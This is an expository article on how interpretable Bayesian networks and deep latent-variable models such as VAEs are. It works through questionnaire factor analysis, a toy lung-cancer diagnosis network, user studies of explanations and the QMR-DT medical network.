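# Interpretability of probabilistic graphical models and deep latent-variable models

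## Graphical models, latent variables and neural decoders

A probabilistic graphical model pairs a joint probability distribution with a graph. Each node stands for a variable, and each missing edge marks a conditional independence, meaning that given the values of certain other variables, knowing one of the two unconnected variables gives no further information about the other. In *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling*, Dieng (2020) lists uses such as finding themes in a collection of documents, modelling speech and modelling the interactions between countries.

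A deep latent-variable model often keeps the same graph but gets its probabilities from neural networks instead of the small tables and linear formulas that earlier modellers wrote down. These networks fit images, text and other complicated data much better, but they are much harder to interpret by inspection. The interpretability of these models depends largely on what understanding a modeller loses by using neural networks, and in which part of the model.

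### From a graph to a product of factors

Take five yes-or-no variables about a garden path: whether it is the dry season ($S$), whether the sprinkler ran ($K$), whether it rained ($R$), whether the path is wet ($W$) and whether it is slippery ($L$). A table of their joint distribution needs $2^5 - 1 = 31$ numbers, and hardly anyone could fill it in from experience. Now draw arrows from season to sprinkler and to rain, from sprinkler and rain to the wet path, and from the wet path to slipperiness. The joint distribution becomes

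$$p(S,K,R,W,L) = p(S)\,p(K \mid S)\,p(R \mid S)\,p(W \mid K,R)\,p(L \mid W),$$

which needs $1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11$ numbers. Each of them answers a question that a gardener would understand, such as how often the path is wet when it has rained and the sprinkler was off.

A model of this sort, with directed edges and no cycles, is a Bayesian network. The general rule is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

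The formal definition in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) instead starts from the independences, requiring each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The two definitions are equivalent. In the garden example, someone who already knows that the path is wet learns nothing more about whether it is slippery from knowing the season, which is why no arrow joins season and slipperiness.

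The arrows need not represent causes, although they do here. Moran and Aragam (2025) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that the chain rule of probability lets the same distribution factorise over several different graphs. Reading an arrow causally requires a further assumption about what would happen under an intervention.

Some graphical models have no arrows at all. *Tensor Logic* (2025) gives the form that covers both kinds,

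$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi_1(x_{C_1})\,\psi_2(x_{C_2})\cdots\psi_m(x_{C_m}).$$

Each factor $\psi_i$ takes a small group $C_i$ of the variables and returns a nonnegative number, and dividing the product of the factors by the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In a Bayesian network the factors are already conditional probabilities, so $Z = 1$. An undirected factor is harder to interpret because it is only a score for how well the values of its variables fit together.

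Answering a question with such a model means multiplying factors and summing out the variables nobody asked about. The order of the sums matters a great deal. Suppose four variables form a chain, $A \to B \to C \to D$, and each has ten possible values. Computing $p(d)$ from the full joint table means going through 10,000 entries. But the sums can move inward:

$$p(d) = \sum_c p(d \mid c) \sum_b p(c \mid b) \sum_a p(b \mid a)\,p(a).$$

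The innermost sum gives ten numbers, one for each value of $b$. The next sum depends on $A$ only through these numbers, and the same pattern continues down the chain. Each step takes 100 multiplications, so the whole calculation takes 300. The short lists of numbers passed along the edges are called messages, and algorithms that compute posteriors by such local calculations are called message-passing algorithms. On a chain or tree of discrete variables, one sweep of messages in each direction gives every marginal probability exactly. The intermediate results can also be interpreted. In this chain, for example, the first message is the distribution of $B$.

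Inference is harder on graphs with loops. Merging variables can always turn such a graph into a tree, but according to *Tensor Logic*, this "join tree" may be exponentially larger than the original model. Exact inference is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every graph, and the tutorial *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, by Maasch, Neiswanger and colleagues, stresses that the difficulty depends heavily on the graph's structure. A model can therefore have a readable diagram even when exact inference is infeasible.

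### Variables that nobody measures

A latent variable is part of the model but never appears in the data. The Emotion Regulation Questionnaire, which the psychologist Gross and colleagues developed, shows why one is useful. According to *Emotion Regulation Questionnaire-Adapted and Individual Differences in Emotion Regulation*, it has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It is meant to measure two tendencies: cognitive reappraisal (changing how one thinks about a situation) and expressive suppression (not showing what one feels). Six statements concern reappraisal and four concern suppression, as *Evaluation of the effectiveness of a 7-week minimal guided and unguided cognitive behavioral therapy-based stress-management APP for students* reports. One suppression statement is "When I am feeling positive emotions, I am careful not to express them."

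Nobody can observe the tendencies directly, so a model treats them as two latent variables, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, which generate the ten answers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_{10})$. Its graph has an arrow from each latent variable to each answer, and no arrows between answers. This is a strong assumption, because it means any correlation between two answers has to come from the two tendencies.

Four distributions recur in every model of this kind, and Tianhua Chen (2025), in *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI*, builds a survey of the field around them and the joint distribution:

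- The prior, $p(z)$, describes how the tendencies vary across people before anyone has seen an answer. The usual choice is a standard Gaussian for each, independent of the other. For this questionnaire that is a reasonable choice, since studies have found the two strategies to be statistically independent.
- The likelihood, $p(x \mid z)$, describes how a person with given tendencies answers.
- The marginal likelihood, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, is the probability of the answers once the tendencies have been averaged out.
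- The posterior, $p(z \mid x) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z)/p(x)$, describes what one should believe about a person's tendencies after seeing the answers.

Fitting the model means choosing parameters that make the observed answers probable. Using it to learn about a person means computing the posterior.

### One diagram, 30 parameters or 1,674

So far the diagram leaves open what function turns two tendencies into ten answers. Factor analysis, the classical choice, makes it linear:

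$$x_j = m_j + b_{j1} z_1 + b_{j2} z_2 + \varepsilon_j, \qquad j = 1,\dots,10.$$

Here $m_j$ is the average answer to item $j$, the $b$'s are called loadings, and $\varepsilon_j$ is Gaussian noise. There are 20 loadings and 10 means, 30 parameters altogether. (The ten noise variances are left out, because the neural version below needs the same ten.)

Each of the 30 numbers can be interpreted directly. For example, if the loading of item 3 on reappraisal is 0.8, people who are one standard deviation higher on reappraisal answer item 3 an average of 0.8 points higher, whatever their level of suppression and their starting level of reappraisal. A loading of zero means the graph has no arrow from that factor to that item. Moran and Aragam describe how analysts find groups of measurements by looking at the non-zero loadings for each factor. With this questionnaire, one would hope to find six for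 one factor and four for the other. However, when the factors are Gaussian, the data determine the loadings only up to a rotation. Deep models have a worse form of this identifiability problem.

Now replace the linear formula with a small neural network that has one hidden layer of 128 units:

$$h = \tanh(W_1 z + c_1), \qquad x = W_2 h + c_2 + \varepsilon.$$

The decoder is the part of a model that maps latent variables to a distribution over data. This one has 1,674 parameters: $2 \times 128 = 256$ weights into the hidden layer, 128 offsets in that layer, $128 \times 10 = 1{,}280$ weights from it to the output, and 10 output offsets.

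The diagram still has two nodes above, ten below and twenty arrows, and the answers are still independent given the tendencies. Moran and Aragam likewise observe that, in general, the deep model differs from the linear one only in using a nonlinear map instead of a linear one. The opacity comes from the conditional distributions, which the diagram never described. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, note that modellers traditionally used a lookup table or a linear model for each conditional in a directed graph. In the newer models, they write, "inside each conditional may hide a complex (deep) neural network".

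Why can nobody read the 1,674 numbers one at a time? Consider the weight from reappraisal to hidden unit 57. It affects all ten answers at once, by amounts that depend on ten other weights, on the unit's offset and on where the person stands on both tendencies. Even the label "57" is arbitrary, because renumbering the hidden units leaves the function exactly as it was. The nearest thing to a loading is the slope of the expected answer,

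$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid z]}{\partial z_k} = \sum_{m=1}^{128} (W_2)_{jm}\,(1 - h_m^2)\,(W_1)_{mk}.$$

In factor analysis this slope is $b_{jk}$ for everyone, but in the neural model it is a sum of 128 terms and varies from person to person.

The parameter count somewhat overstates the loss of interpretability in an example this small. With only two latent variables, a psychologist could plot each of the ten expected answers as a surface over a plane and read the function that way, even though no individual weight is readable. This quickly stops working as the number of latent variables grows, since nobody can plot a function of fifty variables.

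A neural decoder's extra parameters let it represent patterns that factor analysis cannot. As Tianhua Chen explains for a closely related model, a linear map of a Gaussian variable plus Gaussian noise is again Gaussian. Whatever the loadings, the model's ten answers therefore form a single elliptical cloud, fully described by its means and covariances. If people at both extremes of reappraisal agreed with an item while those in the middle disagreed, no loading could express that pattern, but a small network could. Kingma and Welling make the strong general claim that a neural decoder lets the distribution of the data contain almost arbitrary dependencies, even when every factor in the graph is simple. Modelling the pixels of a photograph requires this flexibility, though modelling ten questionnaire items may not.

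### The variational autoencoder

Swapping the decoder has a second cost, which falls on the posterior. In factor analysis the posterior is Gaussian, and its mean follows from the parameters already fitted:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] = (I + B^\top \Sigma^{-1} B)^{-1} B^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - m),$$

where $B$ collects the loadings and $\Sigma$ the noise variances. Each answer moves the estimate by a fixed amount. With a neural decoder, the integral in $p(x)$ generally has no closed form, and without $p(x)$ there is no exact posterior. Message passing does not rescue the calculation either, because the messages are integrals of the same kind.

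The variational autoencoder, or VAE, gets around this with a second network. Its prior is usually the standard Gaussian, and its decoder is a network like the one above. The addition is a recognition network, also called an encoder, which takes an observation $x$ and puts out a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent variable. Together they define an approximate posterior, $q(z \mid x)$. Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for every data point. The recognition network does the job for all of them in one pass, a saving that goes by the name of amortised inference. (In some models the recognition network supplies only one term of the posterior, and message passing through an explicit graph does the rest.)

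Dieng therefore identifies two places where neural networks enter a latent-variable model, the likelihood and the approximate posterior. The distinction matters for interpretability because the decoder is part of the claim about how the data arise, while the recognition network is only used to infer the latent variables. The recognition network is still opaque, and for the questionnaire, one with 128 hidden units would add another 1,924 parameters, whereas factor analysis can infer the latent variables with the parameters it already has.

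Training adjusts both networks together so as to raise a single quantity, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Kingma and Welling derive it from an identity that holds for any choice of $q$:

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)}_{\ge 0}.$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Because the divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO cannot exceed the log-likelihood of the data. Nobody can compute the last term, because it contains the true posterior, but the ELBO does not and is easy to estimate. Raising the ELBO increases the likelihood, reduces the approximation error, or does both.

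Splitting $p(x,z)$ into likelihood and prior gives the form that most people remember:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is a reconstruction term. It measures how probable the original observation is under the decoder's output when latent values are drawn from the approximate posterior. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, this reduces to a squared error. The remaining term penalizes moving the posterior away from the prior. For one latent variable with a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$. If the recognition network puts a person at $\mu = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the penalty is about 0.82, and the reconstruction term must improve by at least that much to offset it. If the network returns the prior for everybody, the penalty is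 zero and the latent variables carry no information about anyone, which is known as latent-variable collapse.

The ELBO involves random draws of $z$, and gradients do not pass through a random draw. The reparameterisation trick solves this by drawing noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and setting $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, which makes $z$ a differentiable function of the recognition network's outputs, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Each training step takes a small batch of data, computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each item, draws the noise, decodes $z$, evaluates the ELBO, and adjusts the parameters of both networks slightly to increase it.

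The latent values read off a trained VAE come from $q(z \mid x)$, which only approximates the true posterior. The KL divergence from $q(z \mid x)$ to the true posterior equals the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO. Nobody can compute the log-likelihood exactly, so the size of the error is usually unknown.

### Three questions about reading a model

The questionnaire distinguishes several senses of "interpretable". One is that the structure is readable, so that the graph shows which variables depend directly on which. Factor analysis and the neural decoder do equally well here because they share a graph. Another is that the parameters are readable, which is true of factor analysis but not of the neural decoder. A third is that someone knows what the latent variables stand for, which can't be determined from the graph or the parameters.

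Gross and colleagues wrote their items to capture two tendencies they had already named, so the factors' intended meaning was set before any data were collected. A psychologist who ran the same factor analysis on ten items of unknown origin would get loadings that are just as easy to read, but would still have to decide what to call the factors. Conversely, somebody could fit the 1,674-parameter decoder to the questionnaire and find that one latent variable closely tracks a separate test of reappraisal. That variable's meaning would then be fairly well established, even though the decoder's weights would be opaque.

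The importance of the last question depends on what the latent variables are for. Yen-Chi Chen (2025), in *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models*, distinguishes latent variables that represent scientific constructs from those that serve as tools for generating data. In factor analysis, they represent constructs based on domain knowledge, and analysts need a theoretical or statistical reason to change the latent structure. In VAEs and diffusion models (image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step), they serve mainly to build a flexible distribution. Their individual meaning is often secondary, and engineers freely change the architecture if doing so improves the output.

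Moran and Aragam put the same contrast in statistical terms. Someone interested in generation judges a model only by how closely its distribution matches that of the data, while someone interested in understanding judges it by whether its latent variables and decoder are correct. A model can match the data distribution perfectly and still have the wrong latent variables or decoder, because quite different internal mechanisms can produce the same distribution.

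Both accounts describe purposes, and in practice people mix them. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) reports that biologists train VAEs on protein data hoping the latent variables will reveal how the proteins evolved, but warns that those variables change from one training run to the next. A tool built for generation is then used as a scientific construct, without the theory that gave the construct its meaning. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) similarly argues that the deep layers of generative models often only make the distribution flexible. It proposes keeping several latent layers but making them discrete, inside a directed graphical model whose parameters can be identified from the data.

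Dieng describes a trade-off between interpretability and flexibility. Graphical models let a researcher specify a process by which the data arise, using meaningful latent variables, and express uncertainty about what is unknown. However, they tend to be too rigid for large, high-dimensional data such as images and language. Deep learning is flexible but lacks interpretability and, in Dieng's view, calibration, meaning probabilities that match how often things happen. Dieng acknowledges that "flexibility often comes in the way of interpretability" but does not regard the conflict as inevitable. In the thesis, Dieng aims to combine the advantages of both approaches by putting neural networks inside graphical models. The resulting models should generalise beyond the training data, scale, and have interpretable latent variables.

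Much then depends on how one measures interpretability. Dieng uses either proxies for mutual information, which is roughly how much information the latent variables carry about the data, or the accuracy of a classifier that takes the latent variables as input. These are good tests for collapse but weaker tests of whether the latent variables are meaningful. Rotating the questionnaire's two factors by 45 degrees leaves the mutual information unchanged, and a linear classifier does just as well as before, but each latent variable becomes an equal blend of reappraisal and suppression, which psychologists have no name for.

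## A Bayesian network for medical diagnosis

The builders of a Bayesian network for medical diagnosis choose and name its variables before they assign any probabilities, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the variables stand for. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) reproduces a small example from a textbook by Korb and Nicholson. It has five variables: whether the air where the patient lives is highly polluted ($P$), and whether the patient smokes ($S$), has lung cancer ($C$), has a positive chest X-ray ($X$) and is short of breath ($D$, for dyspnoea). Cancer is the variable to infer. It is latent when the patient arrives but, unlike a psychological tendency, can be confirmed by a biopsy. The numbers describe a toy scenario and are not a guide to real patients.

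### Ten numbers and six missing arrows

Arrows run from pollution and smoking to cancer, and from cancer to the X-ray and breathlessness, so the joint distribution is

$$p(P,S,C,X,D) = p(P)\,p(S)\,p(C \mid P,S)\,p(X \mid C)\,p(D \mid C).$$

The whole model fits in a short table:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| High pollution | 0.10 |
| Smoker | 0.30 |
| Cancer, given high pollution and smoking | 0.05 |
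| Cancer, given high pollution and no smoking | 0.02 |
| Cancer, given low pollution and smoking | 0.03 |
| Cancer, given low pollution and no smoking | 0.001 |
| Positive X-ray, given cancer | 0.90 |
| Positive X-ray, given no cancer | 0.20 |
| Breathlessness, given cancer | 0.65 |
| Breathlessness, given no cancer | 0.30 |

As in the garden path example, an unrestricted joint distribution would need 31 numbers, rather than the ten above. A specialist could look up or dispute each of the ten separately.

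The saving comes from the missing arrows. Five variables make ten pairs, and only four pairs have an arrow. Each of the other six corresponds to a medical assumption that a doctor could dispute:

- Pollution and smoking: people in polluted areas smoke exactly as often as everyone else. But poor districts often have both dirtier air and more smokers.
- Smoking and breathlessness: among people without lung cancer, smokers are short of breath no more often than non-smokers. This is the easiest assumption to attack, since smoking also causes bronchitis and emphysema.
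- Pollution and breathlessness: dirty air affects breathing only by causing cancer. Anyone who treats asthma would deny this.
- Smoking and the X-ray: among people without cancer, smokers get no more false alarms than non-smokers. A radiologist might reply that smokers' lungs often have other damage that looks suspicious on film.
- Pollution and the X-ray: the same holds for people who breathe dirty air. But years of inhaling dust can scar a lung that has no tumour.
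- The X-ray and breathlessness: among cancer patients, those with a positive X-ray are no more breathless than those with a negative one. But a large tumour is both easier to see and more likely to obstruct breathing, and in people without cancer, pneumonia can cause both findings.

A doctor who wins one of these arguments can change just one part of the model. Adding an arrow from smoking to breathlessness expands the breathlessness table from two numbers to four, bringing the network's total to 12, and leaves the other tables unchanged. Without this arrow, breathlessness multiplies the odds of cancer by $0.65/0.30 \approx 2.2$ for every patient. With it, if half of all smokers without cancer were short of breath and the probability for smokers with cancer stayed at 0.65, the multiplier for smokers would drop to 1.3.

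### From an X-ray to a diagnosis

Before any tests, the probability of cancer is an average over the four combinations of pollution and smoking:

$$p(C) = 0.1 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.05 + 0.1 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.02 + 0.9 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.03 + 0.9 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.001 = 0.01163,$$

or about 1.2%. Now the X-ray comes back positive. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(C \mid X) = \frac{0.90 \cdot 0.01163}{0.90 \cdot 0.01163 + 0.20 \cdot 0.98837} = \frac{0.01047}{0.20814} \approx 0.050.$$

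The probability has quadrupled, but it is still only 5.0%. Out of 10,000 patients, about 116 have cancer, and 105 of these have a positive X-ray. Of the 9,884 without cancer, 1,977 also have a positive X-ray, so false positives outnumber true positives by almost 19 to 1.

Anyone who finds the 5% implausible can trace it to its inputs. A radiologist who thinks the false-alarm rate should be 0.10 instead of 0.20 can change it and get 9.6%. With the original tables, the probability rises to 10.3% if the patient is also short of breath, and to 24% if the patient is a smoker as well.

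### Explaining away

The two causes interact in a less obvious way. In this network pollution and smoking are independent, so learning that a patient lives in a polluted area leaves the probability of smoking at 0.30. Suppose, however, that the patient is known to have cancer. The four terms in the sum for $p(C)$ now serve as weights for the four possible histories, and smoking accounts for two of them:

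$$p(S \mid C) = \frac{0.0015 + 0.0081}{0.01163} \approx 0.83.$$

If the doctor then learns that pollution is high, only the two high-pollution terms remain:

$$p(S \mid C, P = \text{high}) = \frac{0.0015}{0.0015 + 0.0014} \approx 0.52.$$

Pollution could also explain the cancer, so there is less reason to suspect smoking. This effect is called explaining away, and it occurs when two independent causes become dependent once we observe their common effect. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, illustrates it with a doctoral student whose experiments give disappointing results. Finding a bug in the code makes it less likely that the underlying theory is wrong.

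The graph alone shows only that the two causes can become dependent. Whether learning of one makes the other more or less likely depends on the probability table. If pollution and smoking together caused cancer with a probability above 0.6, instead of 0.05, learning of high pollution would make smoking more likely in a cancer patient, because the combination would be much more dangerous than either cause alone. The size of the effect also depends on how strong the evidence of cancer is. If the doctor has only a positive X-ray, the probability of smoking is 0.321, and learning of high pollution lowers it only to 0.320.

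A person can understand every arrow and number in a five-node network and still be surprised by what follows from them. In the blog post *Bayesian vs Neural Networks*, Reiter calls Bayesian models transparent but not intuitive, because people can say exactly what the model does but struggle with complex probabilistic reasoning.

### A test on the general public

Babakov and colleagues studied how well people without training cope with Bayesian networks. They recruited 124 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and required at least a technical or community college education. Most participants were between 25 and 44 and had little experience of Bayesian networks. After an introduction to nodes, arrows and probability tables, they took a five-question quiz, partly about the lung cancer network. The introduction did not cover explaining away, which the researchers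 thought might be too difficult for the general public.

The researchers excluded three submissions, two that were hasty and meaningless and one written by an AI, which left 121 participants. Of these, 84% correctly identified "smoking causes lung cancer" from three causal statements, and 85% understood that an X-ray result can change the probabilities of other variables, against the direction of the arrows. Only 65% could identify an example of a node. The right answer was "Patient lives in a polluted area", but 22 people chose "The probability that a patient has lung cancer", which confuses a variable with its probability, and 16 chose an arrow. Half the participants got all five questions right, and another 29% made one mistake.

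The researchers then removed eight people who had finished in under 15 minutes and 25 who had scored below four out of five on the quiz, a fifth of all participants. The ratings therefore come from the remaining 88 people, nearly all of whom had a good grasp of the basics.

The main task used a different network, about car accidents and insurance costs, and each participant saw one of two scenarios. In one, a car has anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical bills come to about $10,000. Given these facts, the model's probability of severe damage to the car rises from 12.8% to 55.3%. In the other scenario, the medical bills are high, but the car is very sturdy and cheap to repair, so the evidence about how serious the accident was conflicts.

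Participants first saw the prediction without an explanation. On a five-point scale, most rated it clear and generally thought it justified, but the vast majority said they needed an explanation. They then saw two chains of reasoning, drawn on the network and written out in words. In one chain, anti-lock brakes suggest a mild accident, high medical costs suggest a severe one, and on balance severe damage becomes slightly more likely. Most participants then gave high ratings for the clarity of the reasoning and for how much the explanation helped them understand and increased their trust.

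This is encouraging, but people rated different statements before and after the explanation, and no control group read an unhelpful text of the same length. Asking people whether an explanation increased their trust can also bias them toward saying yes.

The written comments are more informative. Several participants correctly noticed that the text described a change as weak while the diagram showed a large one. This happened because the text covered a single chain, while the diagram showed the result of all the evidence together. Others asked where the starting probabilities and cost figures came from, and why "no damage" was initially the most likely state when some damage seems almost inevitable in an accident. Even a readable table of probabilities may leave such questions unanswered, because it doesn't record who chose the numbers or on what evidence.

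The study did not include a neural network, so it provides no evidence that people understand a Bayesian network better than a neural model with an explanation. It also measured participants' opinions far more than their performance. Apart from the quiz, participants did not have to predict what the model would do, find errors in it or use it to make a decision, and Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that responses might differ if people had to rely on the predictions in high-stakes situations. Participants may also have owed much of their understanding to familiar names such as "Airbag", an objection that applies to graphical models in general.

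### When doctors used the explanations

Babakov and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that tested explanations of Bayesian networks on people, one with 16 medical experts and one with 25 computer scientists and engineers. They missed a smaller but better-designed experiment from the early 1990s, which Suermondt and Cooper describe in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*. It tested INSITE, a program that identifies which findings and chains of reasoning account for a network's conclusion, on ALARM, a 37-node network that interprets monitor readings during surgery.

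Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each diagnosed ten cases, first unaided and then with ALARM's probabilities. For half of the cases they could also ask INSITE for explanations. Participants added new wrong diagnoses to their list after using ALARM in 7 of the 65 assessments without explanations and 1 of the 65 with them.

Despite this benefit, participants rated the computer's advice about equally helpful with and without explanations. They judged ALARM's model too simple in 24 assessments with explanations and 14 without, although this difference could be due to chance. A good explanation may well lower someone's opinion of a model by showing what the model leaves out, so a rise in trust is a poor measure of understanding.

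The experiment has two weaknesses. The same 13 people supplied all 130 assessments, so these are weaker evidence than 130 independent assessments would be. Suermondt and Cooper also deliberately chose cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, so agreeing with the computer always counted as an improvement. They did not test whether explanations would help a doctor notice when the network was wrong.

### 534 diseases and 4,040 findings

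A reader can take in a network of five or even 37 nodes at a glance, but QMR-DT, which covers the whole of internal medicine, is far larger. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) built it by converting the knowledge base of an older diagnostic program, as they describe in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. It has 534 diseases in an upper layer, 4,040 findings (symptoms, test results and items of medical history) in a lower layer, and 40,740 arrows, each running from a disease to a finding. Later papers round the number of diseases up to 600.

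On average, ten diseases can cause each finding. A full table for ten two-valued causes has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ entries, more than any physician could sensibly supply. Shwe and colleagues therefore assume a "noisy-OR": each disease that is present gets its own independent chance to produce the finding, and the finding is absent only if all of them fail. If $q_j$ is the probability that disease $j$ produces the finding on its own, then

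$$p(\text{finding absent} \mid \text{diseases}) = (1 - q_0) \prod_{j\ \text{present}} (1 - q_j).$$

The extra term $q_0$, called the leak, accounts for false-positive tests and diseases outside the network. Suppose a patient has two diseases that produce a finding with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the leak is 0.01. The finding is absent with probability $0.99 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.8 \approx 0.40$ and present with probability 0.60. The lung cancer table nearly has this form. If 0.001 is the leak, the entries for smoking alone and pollution alone imply a probability of 0.048 for the two together, compared with 0.05 in the table.

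With the noisy-OR, a finding with ten causes needs 11 parameters instead of 1,024. The whole network has about 45,000 parameters, counting one prior probability per disease and ignoring adjustments for age and sex. That is 27 times as many as the neural decoder for the questionnaire has, but each one has a plain meaning, such as how often patients with a certain disease have a certain symptom.

The paper also explains where the network's probabilities come from, which the insurance study's participants had asked, but the explanation is not entirely reassuring. The priors come from statistics on about 192,000 patients discharged from US hospitals in 1984, and the disease categories in those statistics closely matched the network's in only about 60% of cases. The 40,740 disease–finding probabilities take just five values, from 0.025 to 0.985, because the older program graded frequencies from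 1 to 5 and one of its developers translated the grades into probabilities. One author judged the leaks for a sample of 44 findings, and the leaks for all 4,040 findings are based on a straight line fitted to those judgements, which explained 41% of their variance.

Shwe and colleagues give counterexamples to their own assumptions. The network treats diseases as independent of one another, but a patient with a narrowed aortic valve is much more likely to have heart failure. The noisy-OR suits diverticulitis and colon cancer, which cause bleeding into the gut by separate mechanisms, but it is less suited to myeloma and an overactive parathyroid, which both weaken muscles by raising calcium in the blood. Some arrows also point the wrong way. The network treats diabetes and a history of smoking as effects of a heart attack. Given the heart attack, learning that the patient has diabetes should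 make smoking less likely through explaining away, but with the arrows reversed it doesn't change the probability of smoking.

A clinician can find such faults by reading the model, which is a real advantage. Readability also helped in the evaluation that Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) report in the second part of the paper. In one test case, the network gave the correct diagnosis, a hormonal disorder called primary aldosteronism, a probability of exactly zero. The team traced this to the prior for men. The hospital statistics listed 3,000 patients with the disorder, 3,000 of them women, so the conversion procedure had given men a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The team changed that one number and ran the case again. The error was found only through a test, but its cause was then simple to find and correct.

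The network did about as well as the older program on 23 cases with a single disease. Giving every disease the same prior did not significantly change how highly the network ranked the right answer, but giving every finding the same leak made the rankings significantly worse. At least on these cases, the priors based on doubtful hospital statistics mattered less than the obscure leak terms.

In *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, Heckerman and Shwe (1993) used 20 harder cases, taken from published reports of real patients whose diagnoses had been established by autopsy. Many of the patients had several diseases. Heckerman and Shwe compared the noisy-OR network with two simpler models that used the same probabilities but different independence assumptions. One of these considered each disease in isolation, so it could not explain away a disease by lowering its probability when another disease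 accounted for the same finding. This model therefore tended to give many diseases a high probability when a patient had many symptoms. In the first case, it gave 43 of the top 50 diseases a probability above one half, while the noisy-OR network did so for only five.

The noisy-OR network is readable and agreed best with the autopsies overall, but in three of the 20 cases it ranked a true diagnosis only 74th, 116th and 212th.

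### Fifty years for one diagnosis

Explaining away also makes the network hard to compute with. An absent finding is easy to handle because, by the noisy-OR formula, its probability is a product with one factor per disease, so each disease can be adjusted separately. The probability of a present finding is one minus such a product, which does not split up by disease, so the belief in each possible cause depends on the others. With two present findings, whose products are $A$ and $B$, the calculation involves $(1-A)(1-B) = 1 - A - B + AB$, which has four terms, and each further present finding doubles the number of terms.

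Jaakkola and Jordan (1999), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, applied this to difficult hospital cases, where the median of 36 present findings gives $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, terms. They estimated that the best exact algorithm for this network would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. A machine a thousand times faster would still need about 18 days. General-purpose message passing is even less practical, because the largest group of variables it would have to merge typically has about 150 members, and a table over that group would need around $2^{150}$ entries.

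In practice people approximate. Middleton and colleagues used random sampling, which took an average of 94 minutes per case, against 5 to 20 seconds for the older program. Jaakkola and Jordan instead use a variational method, a relative of the one that trains VAEs. Write the probability of a present finding as $1 - e^{-x}$, where $x$ is a sum with one term for each disease that is present (plus the leak). The logarithm of this expression is a concave function of $x$, so any tangent line lies above it, which gives

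$$1 - e^{-x} \le e^{\lambda x - c(\lambda)}$$

for a suitable constant $c(\lambda)$. The right-hand side is once again a product over diseases, so the finding no longer ties them together. The algorithm then looks for the slopes $\lambda$ that make the approximation as tight as possible.

Approximate inference makes the network's diagnoses harder to interpret. A doctor can still read every number in the network, but the probability on the screen comes from an approximation whose error is usually unknown. Middleton and colleagues had no exact answers to compare with, so they ran the sampler twice and checked whether the results agreed. The two runs agreed on the simple cases, but on many of the difficult ones they agreed only after the team improved the algorithm.

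Peharz writes that graphical models may be easy to represent but "hard to run". A neural classifier that maps symptoms to a diagnosis produces its output in one pass, but it can only predict what it was trained to predict. The Bayesian network can also predict which symptom to expect next, or compute how likely a patient with a given disease is to be a smoker.

### Why clinics seldom use them

Suermondt and Cooper cite a 1981 survey in which physicians' most prominent requirement for a medical expert system was that it could explain its advice. Although this requirement should have favored Bayesian networks, *Bayesian networks in healthcare* (Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues, 2021) found little evidence that clinics had adopted them.

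Their review narrowed 3,810 papers down to 116, published between 2012 and 2018, which proposed 111 different systems. They sorted the obstacles mentioned in the papers into six groups: inadequate data, clinicians' resistance to new technology, lack of clinical credibility, no demonstrated effect on clinical decisions, poor predictive accuracy, and no evidence that a model works on other populations. They list interpretability as a benefit of Bayesian networks and a way to overcome resistance. It could plausibly help with credibility too, since a doctor can check whether a network includes the well-known risk factors. But interpretability doesn't fill in missing patient records or show that a model improves care.

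Bayesian networks also have practical drawbacks. Software often requires users to divide continuous measurements such as blood pressure into categories, which loses information and doesn't match how clinicians think. Building a network from expert judgement is slow. The later version of the knowledge base behind QMR-DT took more than 20 person-years, and some researchers now hope that language models can do some of this work.

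The six groups are weaker evidence about causes than they may seem. They record what the systems' builders chose to write about, and most wrote little about obstacles. Kyrimi and colleagues did not ask hospitals why they had rejected a system. They also excluded neural networks, so the review can't establish whether opaque models fared any better. They point out that companies may use Bayesian networks without publishing the fact. For instance, the health company Babylon appeared from its marketing material to be using them.

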